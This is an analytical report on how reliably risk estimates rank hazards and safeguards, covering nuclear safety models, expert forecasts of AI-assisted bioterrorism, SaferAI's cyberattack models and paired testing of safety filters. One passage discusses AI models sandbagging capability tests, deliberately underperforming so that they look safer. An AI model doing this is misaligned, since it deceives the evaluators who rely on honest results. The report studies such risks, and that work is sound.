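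They did not test safeguards either. The ASSURANCE entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists studying how risk assessment helps specify risk reduction measures as one of the aims, but the final report compares accidents, not measures to prevent them. Rae and colleagues name two faults that would particularly damage a comparison of safeguards: using different assumptions or data at different points in an analysis, and making invalid assumptions about how well safeguards work. They class both as serious enough to invalidate an assessment.

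### Rankings of components in a nuclear model

Another way to test a ranking is to vary the uncertain inputs of a single model. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* (2008) does this for a major loss of coolant at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. The model has 44 basic events, such as the failure of a particular component. Each event's probability had a 90% range from a tenth of its median to ten times it. The study drew 4,096 sets of values and ranked the events again for each set.

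It used two common measures of importance. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which total risk would rise if an event were certain to happen. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of total risk that comes from accident sequences that include the event, so ranking events by this measure gives a list of the largest contributors.

The events tied for first place by risk achievement worth stayed first in every run, and those at the bottom stayed at the bottom. Only the middle of the ranking was uncertain, and some events there had a 30% chance of ranking above others that the best estimates placed higher. By the Fussell-Vesely measure, no event was certain to keep its place. The first-place event had a 28% to 46% chance of ranking below each of six others, and the order was even less certain from about seventh place down.

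The difference follows from how the two measures are defined. Risk achievement worth assumes that the component has failed, so its own uncertain failure probability hardly matters, and the result depends mainly on what else would have to go wrong. But an event's share of the risk depends directly on its own probability. An engineer can therefore be more confident about which components would raise the risk most if they failed than about which contribute most to the risk today.

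Even this test covered only uncertainty in the numbers, because every run used the same accident sequences. It also assumed that the uncertain inputs were independent, except that identical components shared the same value. If other inputs had errors in common, the ranking could be more stable than the results suggest.

A component can also rank lower on average but still have a fair chance of being more important. *Importance Measures in presence of uncertainties* (Baraldi, Zio and Compare, 2008) gives an example in which component A's importance lies between 0.0141 and 0.0155 and component B's between 0.002 and 0.0178, with all values in each range equally likely. A is more important on average, but if the two values are independent, there is a 19% chance that B is more important.

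These uncertainties matter when plant owners use the rankings to decide which equipment needs the strictest maintenance and quality checks. The reactor study used thresholds on the two measures to sort the events into categories of safety significance. Eight events most probably belonged in a different category from the one the best estimates gave them. Under US nuclear guidance, plant owners should make sure that uncertainty in the data does not affect such categories.

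## Expert forecasts of biological risk with and without safeguards

The teams that assessed the ammonia store could look up how often pipes and loading arms had failed elsewhere. Nobody has such records for epidemics that people cause with the help of AI, so analysts ask experts for estimates, as they do for many inputs to cyberattack models. Experts may agree more about how much a safeguard reduces the risk than about how large the risk is.

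### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey, published in July 2025, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, either deliberately or through a laboratory accident. They estimated it again for several hypothetical advances in large language models, and for one of these advances combined with safeguards.

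| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 5 |

Under the combined safeguards, developers of the most capable models would have to keep the weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. Major economies would also require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

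According to these medians, the package cuts the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of about two-thirds. It removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about 90%. If every estimate in the table were wrong by the same factor, even tenfold, these proportions would not change.

The 90% figure is harder to interpret than it looks, because DNA screening would also obstruct attackers who don't use AI. Suppose the package cut the baseline risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. AI would then account for half of the remaining 0.4%, and the package would have removed 79% of the risk that AI added. To separate the two effects, the experts would also have to estimate the risk with safeguards but without the AI advance. The combined figure also doesn't show which safeguard reduced the risk more, and separate estimates for each safeguard would not determine their joint effect if the same attackers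 could evade both.

### Whether the experts agreed on the ratios

A ratio of two medians may not represent anyone's opinion. For example, three experts might put the risk without safeguards at 0.4%, 1.25% and 2%, and the risk with safeguards at 0.4%, 0.1% and 2%. The medians would be 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the survey, but two of the three experts would think the safeguards don't change the risk.

The important question is therefore how much the ratio varies between experts. The institute's summary and its memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, give group medians and their statistical uncertainty, but not the spread of individual ratios, which could be calculated from each expert's pair of answers alone. By the rule for equally uncertain estimates, the ratios would vary less than the levels only if the two answers had a correlation above 0.5 on a logarithmic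 scale.

Absolute risk estimates varied widely in a later survey by the same institute, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 77 participants were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so even the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

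A risk model by Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit organisation GovAI, provides some indirect evidence about ratios. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti estimated the chance that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic. In this scenario, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the report and made their own estimates.

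| | Risk now | Risk with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |
| Median of the six expert reviewers | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 |
| Closest question in the 2025 survey | 0.3% | about 2% | about 7 |

Righetti and the survey's median respondent differ by a factor of two on both levels but agree on the ratio, as we would expect if experts agree more on ratios than on levels. But Righetti and the expert reviewers differ by factors of 1.3 and 1.75 on the levels and by 2.3 on the ratio, because the reviewers gave a higher figure for today and a lower one for the future. The match with the survey is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Righetti had used other survey answers to set several of his inputs, though he did not know the survey's baseline median when he made his estimate. These comparisons therefore leave open whether experts agree more on ratios than on levels.

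### A laboratory trial as a check

One year of data is not enough to check a forecast of epidemic risk, but the later survey also asked for predictions about an experiment whose results were soon available. The non-profit Active Site was testing whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological questions.

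The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Five people succeeded in the internet-only group and four in the group with language models.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
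| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast was 1.8 times the actual rate for the internet-only group and 5.2 times the actual rate for the group with language models. The forecast ratio between the groups was almost three times the observed ratio, so the comparison was less accurate than the first absolute estimate but more accurate than the second. Forecasters had overrated novices in general, which cancelled out in the ratio, but they had also overrated how much AI would help novices, which did not cancel out because it affected only one group.

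Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and virologists were furthest off, with forecasts 4.6 and 7.7 times the actual rates. Yet the virologists' ratio was closer to the trial's than the superforecasters' was. This looks like shared error, but there were only 17 virologists, and none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. A forecaster who starts from a 30% success rate also can't predict a ratio above 3.3, whatever they think of the technology.

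With only nine successes, the trial measured the ratio imprecisely. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. The forecast ratio of 2.3 lies inside that interval. A standard calculation from the same counts gives intervals of about 3% to 15% for the internet-only group and 2% to 13% for the group with language models. The forecast of 12% for the internet-only group is inside its interval, but the forecast of 27% with language models is above its interval. The predicted difference of 15 percentage points is also too large, since the data are consistent with a difference of at most about seven. The trial therefore shows that forecasters expected too many successes with AI, but it can't establish that their ratio was wrong.

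The organisers made a similar mistake when they chose the number of participants, assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models. Given the internet-only group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the group with language models, 69% of participants completed the cell task, against 55% of the others, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. If that is right, the virologists' forecast of 1.3 was nearly correct and the full group's forecast of 2.3 was too high by a factor of 1.6. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results,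 and its range includes no benefit.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable. Anthropic has since tested newer models with PhD biologists, though on written protocols instead of laboratory work. Access to Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled their performance on a virus reconstruction task, and in a 2026 test, access to Anthropic's models raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.64. These results can't show what a novice would achieve in a laboratory with the same models.

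After learning the trial's results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be an overcorrection. Forecasters had underestimated AI's abilities in the July 2025 survey, when the median respondent did not expect it to match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

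### Why ratios shrink along a pathway

Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a future trial with newer models would change the forecast for 2028. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, and 0.7% if 25% did while the internet-only group stayed at 5%. A fivefold increase in the completion rate therefore only about doubled the estimated risk. At 50% completion, the estimate was 1.3%.

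The difficulty of the later steps of an attack can't by itself explain the smaller ratio. If one in 1,000 people who make a virus manages to start an outbreak, five times as many makers still cause five times as many outbreaks.

The ratio shrinks when some of the risk comes from elsewhere. Novices with AI are only one possible cause of an outbreak, alongside laboratory accidents, states and trained biologists who need no help. If a fraction f of the total risk comes from novices, and their success rate rises r-fold while everything else stays the same, the total rises by a factor of

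1 + f(r − 1)

With r = 5, the forecast rise from 0.3% to 0.7% implies that f is one-third. For a tenfold gain, the formula then gives a fourfold rise to 1.2%, close to the median forecast of 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and they may also have doubted that success in a trial that supplied all the materials would carry over to a real attack. But the formula shows how large the other sources of risk would have to be to account for the smaller ratio.

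A safeguard's effect shrinks in the same way. If novices account for a third of the risk, a measure that halves their success rate removes only a sixth of the total. After a fivefold gain in skill, novices would account for 0.5 of the 0.7 percentage points, and the same measure would remove more than a third. Forecasters therefore have to re-estimate a safeguard's effect on total risk as AI improves, even if its effect on novices stays the same.

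For each of three groups, Righetti's model multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus, the share who would carry out an attack without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. The last column below is the product of his rounded inputs. It adds up to 0.16% now and 1.14% with AI, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from his simulations.

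| Group | Could make a virus, now → with AI | Would try, per million people a year | Epidemic risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| 20 million science and engineering graduates | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.03% → 0.69% |
| 200 million others | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.21% |

In Righetti's simulations, AI multiplies the number of people capable of an attack by 11 but the risk of an epidemic by only 7. The biologists are about a sixth of the people capable today, but they account for about three-quarters of the risk because Righetti thinks they are much more likely to try. AI only doubles their ability, and most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely try.

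Righetti also assumed that easier attacks attract more attackers, which doubles the share of people who try in the two larger groups. The ratio would have shrunk further without this assumption. His rounded inputs give a sevenfold increase in risk if motivation rises and about a fourfold increase if it does not. Several reviewers considered any increase in motivation too speculative, so a large part of the estimated effect depends on a number with hardly any evidence behind it.

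The expert reviewers' ratios shrank at every stage. Their median estimates implied that AI would multiply the number of capable people by 4.7, the risk of an epidemic by 3 and the expected deaths by 1.4. Unlike Righetti, they thought the chance of an attack becoming an epidemic depends on who carries it out. One reviewer expected a molecular biologist to do 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as someone with only a bachelor's degree. If so, AI mainly adds attackers who would do less damage. The reviewers' absolute estimates also became less certain at each stage, with the ranges spanning a factor of about 10 for capable people, 100 for epidemic risk and 1,000 for deaths.

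Computer-based tests come even earlier on the pathway, and developers can run them far more cheaply than a laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models raised novices' accuracy on such tests from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold gain. The paper's headline figure of 4.16, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87, appears to be a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of success rates. Even a 3.4-fold gain is well above anything the laboratory trial suggests. If that gain on computer-based tests becomes the 1.42-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, and novices account for a third of outbreak risk, the total risk rises by 14%. Applying the test result directly to outbreak risk would give a rise of 240%.

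### Orderly answers around an arbitrary number

The forecasts look sensible as a set because risk rises with AI capability, falls with safeguards and stays slightly above the baseline when both are present. Research on how people set prices gives a reason to be cautious about treating this pattern as evidence that the experts understand the relative risks, even if they are unsure of the absolute level.

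Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. This is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just considered. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one. An irrelevant number had set the overall level of their answers, but the answers were still sensible relative to one another, a pattern the researchers called coherent arbitrariness.

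The students' rankings survived an arbitrary starting point, which gives some support to the use of comparisons. But the students could judge directly that a keyboard was worth more to them than a trackball. A forecaster who has put the baseline risk at 0.3% knows that an alarming AI advance should raise it and that safeguards should reverse most of the increase. Answers of 1.25% and 0.4% fit this pattern, but so would 0.6% and 0.35%, or 5% and 1%. Answers only need to be in the right order to be consistent, so consistency is weak evidence for any particular ratio.

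The forecasts are also less consistent across questions than within them. In the later survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. But when Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial in which 25% succeeded, the median risk estimate was 0.7%. If forecasters already expected a result like that, their original estimate should have been close to 0.7%.

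The virology test is another example. Experts in the first survey put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test, which AI turned out to have done already. The institute published that finding before surveying the second panel, but the panel's median was still 0.3%. Medians can conflict even when each person is consistent, and the two panels had different members and slightly different questions. Still, both cases are what we would expect if people choose a familiar small number for the baseline and then adjust it in whatever direction a question suggests.

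Forecasters can agree because they have seen each other's work. Righetti's reviewers read his reasoning before giving their own figures, and he acknowledges that this gave them more detailed information but risked anchoring their estimates to his. In the later survey, the range of outbreak forecasts narrowed considerably in the second round. By then the participants had seen both the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so it is unclear how much they had learned from the results and how much they had moved towards the group.

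A survey organiser could measure anchoring by showing randomly chosen halves of a panel different starting figures, such as 0.01% and 1%. If both halves then gave the same ratio between the risk with and without a safeguard, that ratio would not depend on the anchor. It could still be wrong, for example if everyone overestimated how well DNA suppliers screen their orders. Checking that would require placing test orders with the suppliers.

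## Comparing scenarios in models of AI-enabled cyberattack

In December 2025, SaferAI published nine cyber models. It asked about each part of an attack and calculated the total from the answers, whereas the forecasters in the biological risk surveys gave one probability for a whole outbreak. SaferAI considers the results more useful for relative judgments, such as which risks to address first, than as absolute figures. The models contain enough detail to test some of those judgments.

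### How the models work

The scenarios range from an amateur diverting company payments by phishing to a state stealing weapon designs. SaferAI left out scenarios where it expected AI to make a negligible difference. Each model multiplies the same four factors as the attacker example and breaks the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

In the scenario that SaferAI studied most closely, ten criminal groups each launch 200 ransomware attacks a year on small and medium-sized businesses. The table gives the most likely success rate for each uncertain step if the attackers get no useful help from AI. It also shows which steps SaferAI re-estimated for attackers with AI.

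| Step | Success rate without AI | Estimated again with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | Yes |
| Running malicious code | 50% | Yes |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | Yes |
| Mapping the network | 85% | No |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | Yes |
| Collecting data | 90% | No |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 90% | No |
| Copying the data out | 85% | No |
| Encrypting files and disabling backups | 80% | Yes |

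Multiplying these together gives a 6.4% chance of success, or 128 successful attacks a year. Each successful attack costs about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery, so the annual harm is roughly $102 million.

SaferAI's researchers set these baseline figures from crime reports, company surveys and similar sources, and a cybersecurity specialist reviewed them. To test the review process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. SaferAI also scaled up the model's ransom payments to cover all known ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year, close to an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. Because the model multiplies its factors, errors in them can offset each other and still produce a realistic total. This check therefore supports the absolute level of ransom payments better than any claim about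 which factor matters most.

SaferAI estimated the effect of AI using the benchmarks Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. It asked, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to get into a network if the group's AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty. It then calculated the harm with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that could solve the hardest tasks.

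SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts about its ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess and a range for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, then revised these 50 estimates after a group discussion. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI used simulated experts, prompting the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists.

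### How simulated experts compared with human ones

SaferAI could compare simulated experts with human experts only on small-business ransomware. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI raises total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

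Multiplication explains how such a large gap can arise. If five success rates are each 6% lower, their product is about 27% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage are each 70% lower, their product is about 37 times lower.

An underestimate like this would not change the ranking of scenarios if it were the same in all of them. But the simulated experts gave lower estimates than the human experts for quantities but not for probabilities, so the effect depends on how AI helps in each scenario. Suppose AI really quadruples the number of attackers in one scenario and doubles the success rate in another. If the simulated experts underestimate the number of attackers with AI by 70%, they estimate a 1.2-fold increase in the first scenario and a twofold increase in the second, which reverses the order. Nobody has checked whether their bias is similar in the other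 eight scenarios, and the human experts may be the ones who are wrong.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Some doubted that AI would bring in many new ransomware groups, because the main barriers are not technical. For example, LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had asked its partners for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, publicly available code.

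In other tests by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts' estimates reflected the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, rose with AI ability, changed sensibly when attackers or defences were stronger, and followed the same trend as estimates from one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues conclude that such estimates are coherent and plausible in direction, but that nobody has shown them to be accurate in absolute terms.

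Even the order of the simulated estimates was sometimes wrong. In some cases the estimated risk was lower for an AI that could do everything a weaker AI could and more. The total risk based on the human experts' estimates always rose with AI ability, but SaferAI notes that the experts saw all the tasks side by side, which may have prompted them to give rising answers.

Jackson and colleagues also raise a problem of circularity, because the simulated experts are the same kind of system as the ones they assess. If these experts underestimated all help from AI by the same factor, the error would cancel when scenarios are compared. But overlooking AI's help with one skill, such as writing deceptive emails, would distort comparisons between scenarios that depend on that skill to different degrees.

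### Two scenarios in which AI appeared to lower risk

The AI of late 2025 reduced the expected harm in two of the nine models, one of espionage by a leading state and the other of ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. SaferAI attributes the rest of the reduction to how it collected the estimates.

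The baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided, with a small chance of very high values. The simulated experts saw these ranges but often gave much narrower, more symmetrical ones for attackers with AI. This can lower the average even when the typical value rises. Suppose an attack without AI typically costs $1 million, with a 90% range of $0.1 million to $10 million. If the cost is lognormal, rare but very expensive attacks raise the average to about $2.7 million. A simulated expert estimates that AI raises the typical cost to $1.5 million, with a range of $0.75 million to $3 million. The average falls to $1.6 million, so AI appears to cut the damage by almost 40%.

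This error cannot cancel when the estimate with AI is compared with the baseline, because it affects only the estimate with AI. It is probably also present in models where the total went up. SaferAI found the same effect on individual factors in several other scenarios, where increases elsewhere outweighed it. The error lowers the estimate with AI most where the baseline range is most lopsided, so a ranking of scenarios by uplift partly reflects the shape of their baseline ranges.

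Having the same experts estimate both scenarios in the same way would fix this problem. The models already include one such comparison, between current AI and the hypothetical AI that solves the hardest tasks. For small-business ransomware, the simulated experts' 90% range for annual harm is $9 million to $1.7 billion with current AI and $30 million to $2.9 billion with the stronger AI. The ranges largely overlap, but both ends are higher with the stronger AI, and the most likely value rises from $103 million to $196 million. This increase is better supported than any comparison with the baseline.

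SaferAI's charts of uplift have a related weakness. Each bar is the average harm with AI divided by the average harm without it. The error bars show the middle half of the estimates with AI, divided by the same baseline average, so they leave out uncertainty in the baseline, although SaferAI's baseline range for getting into a network runs from 25% to 90%.

Including the baseline's uncertainty could make the error bars much wider or much narrower. Suppose AI is estimated to double the harm, and the estimates with and without AI each have a 90% range as wide as the one for current AI, a factor of about 200 from bottom to top. If their errors are independent, the 90% range for the ratio is 0.05 to 85. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.6 to 6.5. A reader cannot tell from the charts which range is closer to the truth. Using the same random draws for the inputs that both estimates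 share would give the right range, but only if the analyst knows which errors they share.

### Which factor gets the credit

SaferAI also asked how much each factor contributes to the increase in risk. When several factors change together, the dollar amount attributed to each depends on the order in which the analyst changes them. In the attacker example, suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the success rate, raising the harm from $20 million to $160 million. The extra attackers add $20 million if the analyst changes their number first, but $80 million if the analyst changes the success rate first.

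Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, average a factor's contribution over every possible order. In dollars, this credits the attackers with $50 million of the $140 million increase and the success rate with $90 million. On a logarithmic scale the order makes no difference, because multiplying becomes adding. If B is a factor's average without AI and U its average with AI, SaferAI's formula for the factor's share reduces to

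share = log(U ÷ B) ÷ (sum of the sizes of log(U ÷ B) over all factors)

In the example, the number of attackers accounts for a third of the change and the success rate accounts for two-thirds. A factor that falls has a negative share.

If the baseline estimate and the estimate with AI are both ten times too high, these shares do not change. But the shares do not show how large the increase is. If AI raised the number of attackers by 2% and the success rate by 4%, the shares would again be about a third and two-thirds. They can therefore show where AI helps most within one scenario, but not which scenario deserves attention.

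None of the four main factors dominated across the nine models. The five most influential attack steps were getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights, spreading, and encrypting files. In the ransomware model, these are exactly the steps that SaferAI estimated again for attackers with AI. To save the experts' time, it skipped any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Raising one such step from 85% to 100% would make attacks succeed only 1.18 times as often. If AI perfected all four skipped steps in the table, attacks would succeed 1.7 times as often, but SaferAI's estimates exclude this possibility because it left those steps' success rates unchanged.

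Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the order of the factors holds when different people give the estimates. On small-business ransomware, the human experts' answers made administrator rights the main reason that current AI raises the success rate. In the simulated experts' most likely values, however, the success rate rises more for running code (from 50% to 61%) than for gaining administrator rights (from 70% to 76%). This check is rough, because SaferAI's attribution uses averages, but it gives no sign that the order is stable.

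The order of the bottlenecks is also fragile. SaferAI reports that attackers without AI fail more often at gaining administrator rights than at spreading through the network, and that current AI reverses this. Yet the most likely baseline success rates are 70% for gaining administrator rights and 65% for spreading, which is the opposite order. The discrepancy probably arises because the range for administrator rights extends down to 25%, which lowers its average to about 60%. A company that spends its security budget on the largest bottleneck would therefore choose differently depending on whether it ranks the steps by average or most likely value.

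### If the tests understate what AI can do

All the estimates with AI assume that benchmark scores show what a model can do. Murray and colleagues warn that testers may not try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities, or the model may sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability). They call this "a massive common cause of underestimation" that would lower the estimated risk in every risk model and outweigh any other uncertainty.

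Measuring ability is difficult even without sandbagging. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. But the system had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder tasks. SaferAI thinks it probably underestimated current AI, because the published scores did not include newer models.

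A shared cause of error cancels out of a comparison only if it changes every estimate by the same factor. In these models, AI ability affects each step differently. The simulated experts thought that current AI already helps amateurs write convincing phishing emails but cannot yet give meaningful help with the sophisticated attacks needed against a large power company. They expected the stronger AI to give that help. If tests understate AI's ability equally in all nine scenarios, and the measured uplift is threefold for phishing and 1.1-fold for power companies, the true uplift might be 3.5-fold and fivefold, which would reverse the ranking.

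Comparisons with a world without AI are the least reliable. The baseline does not depend on any benchmark score, so any error from the scores carries over in full to the estimated uplift. Identifying bottlenecks is also unreliable, because they shift as AI improves.

Other comparisons can hold even if testers misjudge the AI's ability. The identity check and the filter in the attacker example keep the same ranking however capable the AI is, as long as their proportional effects do not change with its ability. A comparison of two AI models also holds if testers have underestimated both to a similar degree. But if only one of them sandbags, the model that looks safer may be the more dangerous one.

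SaferAI's models cannot yet rank safeguards of this kind, because they assume attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the chance of getting that access. This factor would probably vary by scenario, since a filter that stops most amateurs may hardly slow a state.

### Whether to ask about steps or totals

In a 2026 online discussion with SaferAI's researchers, a critic argued that experts would predict annual damage better if asked for it directly, because multiplying estimates for each step leaves out how people react. If attacks became very profitable, their number might rise sharply, and if losses mounted, companies would spend more on defence and governments might intervene. Defenders could also use AI to find flaws in their own software. The critic thought that any of these reactions could change annual damage substantially, and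 that experts would take them into account if asked for the total.

SaferAI's researchers agreed that the models' fixed picture of attack and defence is probably their biggest drawback. They doubted that asking experts directly about total damage would deal with it better, because each expert may imagine a different kind of attack. In their experience, experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. They also cited studies, most of them from the 1990s, in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates.

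The critic replied that easier agreement is a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI's researchers answered that some disagreement about totals comes only from different readings of the question. They would like to use both methods and check one against the other, but had not had the time or money. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that narrow questions don't fully solve the problem, because experts may picture different ways of carrying out each step, and the combined estimates may then not describe a coherent attack.

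The critic has the stronger case on total damage, because a reaction that doubles the number of attacks matters more than a moderate error in one step. Reactions can also change the ranking of scenarios. Higher profits should attract more people to ransomware but have little effect on state espionage, so leaving reactions out should distort the ransomware estimate more than the espionage estimate.

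But someone choosing where to intervene needs to know about the steps. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) directly asked a small group of experts to estimate the damage from self-spreading malware in 2026 with and without a particular AI capability. The experts' median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage was roughly three times as high with the capability widely available, and their median expected damage was two to five times as high. They still disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most.

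Another option is to include defences in the model. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some uncertain quantities affect the probabilities of others. Jackson and colleagues note that standard Bayesian networks cannot directly represent feedback, such as defenders responding to attackers, who then respond in turn.

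In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues were still discussing the December 2025 versions of SaferAI's models. SaferAI has said it is working to add evidence from incident records and tests on realistic simulated networks. Murray and colleagues also propose registering predictions before controlled trials of AI assistance and looking for predicted changes in crime data, although it will be hard to tell which changes AI caused.

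Crime data could also test some comparisons between scenarios. SaferAI modelled ransomware attacks on small and large companies separately, assuming the same type of attacker and method. In the models, AI clearly increases the number of groups that attack small companies but hardly changes the number that attack large ones. If attacks on large companies grow as fast as attacks on small ones, the models' ranking of the two scenarios was wrong, whatever the total damage.

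## Comparing safeguards by their test results

A developer choosing between two filters can run both on the same set of harmful requests and count how many each lets through, rather than rely on forecasts. This works only for safeguards that do the same job. An identity check, for example, can't be tested on a list of requests. The result can still be wrong, because the requests may be a poor sample and graders make mistakes. As with forecasts, the ranking is most reliable when these errors affect both filters equally.

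### Scoring both filters on the same requests

If an analyst tests two filters on different sets of requests, one may do better only because its requests were easier to block. Testing both on the same set makes difficulty a shared error, much of which cancels when the analyst compares the filters request by request. This is called paired analysis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended it for tests of language models, whose developers often announced the higher score without checking whether the gap could be due to chance.

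Suppose a developer runs two filters on the same 200 harmful requests, with these results.

| | Filter 2 misses | Filter 2 blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 misses | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Filter 1 blocks | 4 | 156 | 160 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

Filter 1 misses 20% of the requests and filter 2 misses 13%, a difference of 7 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error from drawing these requests and not others, is 2.8 points for filter 1 and 2.4 for filter 2. If the analyst treats the two results as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.4²) = 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from −0.2 to 14.2 points, so the filters could be equally good.

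For a paired analysis, the analyst scores each request 1 if only filter 1 misses it, −1 if only filter 2 does, and 0 if the filters agree. The average score is (18 − 4) ÷ 200, again 7 points. But the variance of the scores is only 22/200 − 0.07² = 0.105, so the standard error is √(0.105 ÷ 200), or 2.3 points. The interval now runs from 2.5 to 11.5 points, so the same data show that filter 2 is better. With separate sets of requests, the developer would have needed about 520 for each filter to get the same precision.

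Pairing helps more when the filters struggle with the same requests. In this example their results have a correlation of 0.62. In an illustration with a correlation of 0.5, Evan Miller says that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but Miller's own formula gives a half. Miller therefore calculates that reliably detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, when the figure should be about 730. Miller also warns against counting related questions as if they were independent. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, doing so made the standard error look a third of its correct size. A set of 200 requests made up of 20 ideas, each worded in ten ways, has the same problem.

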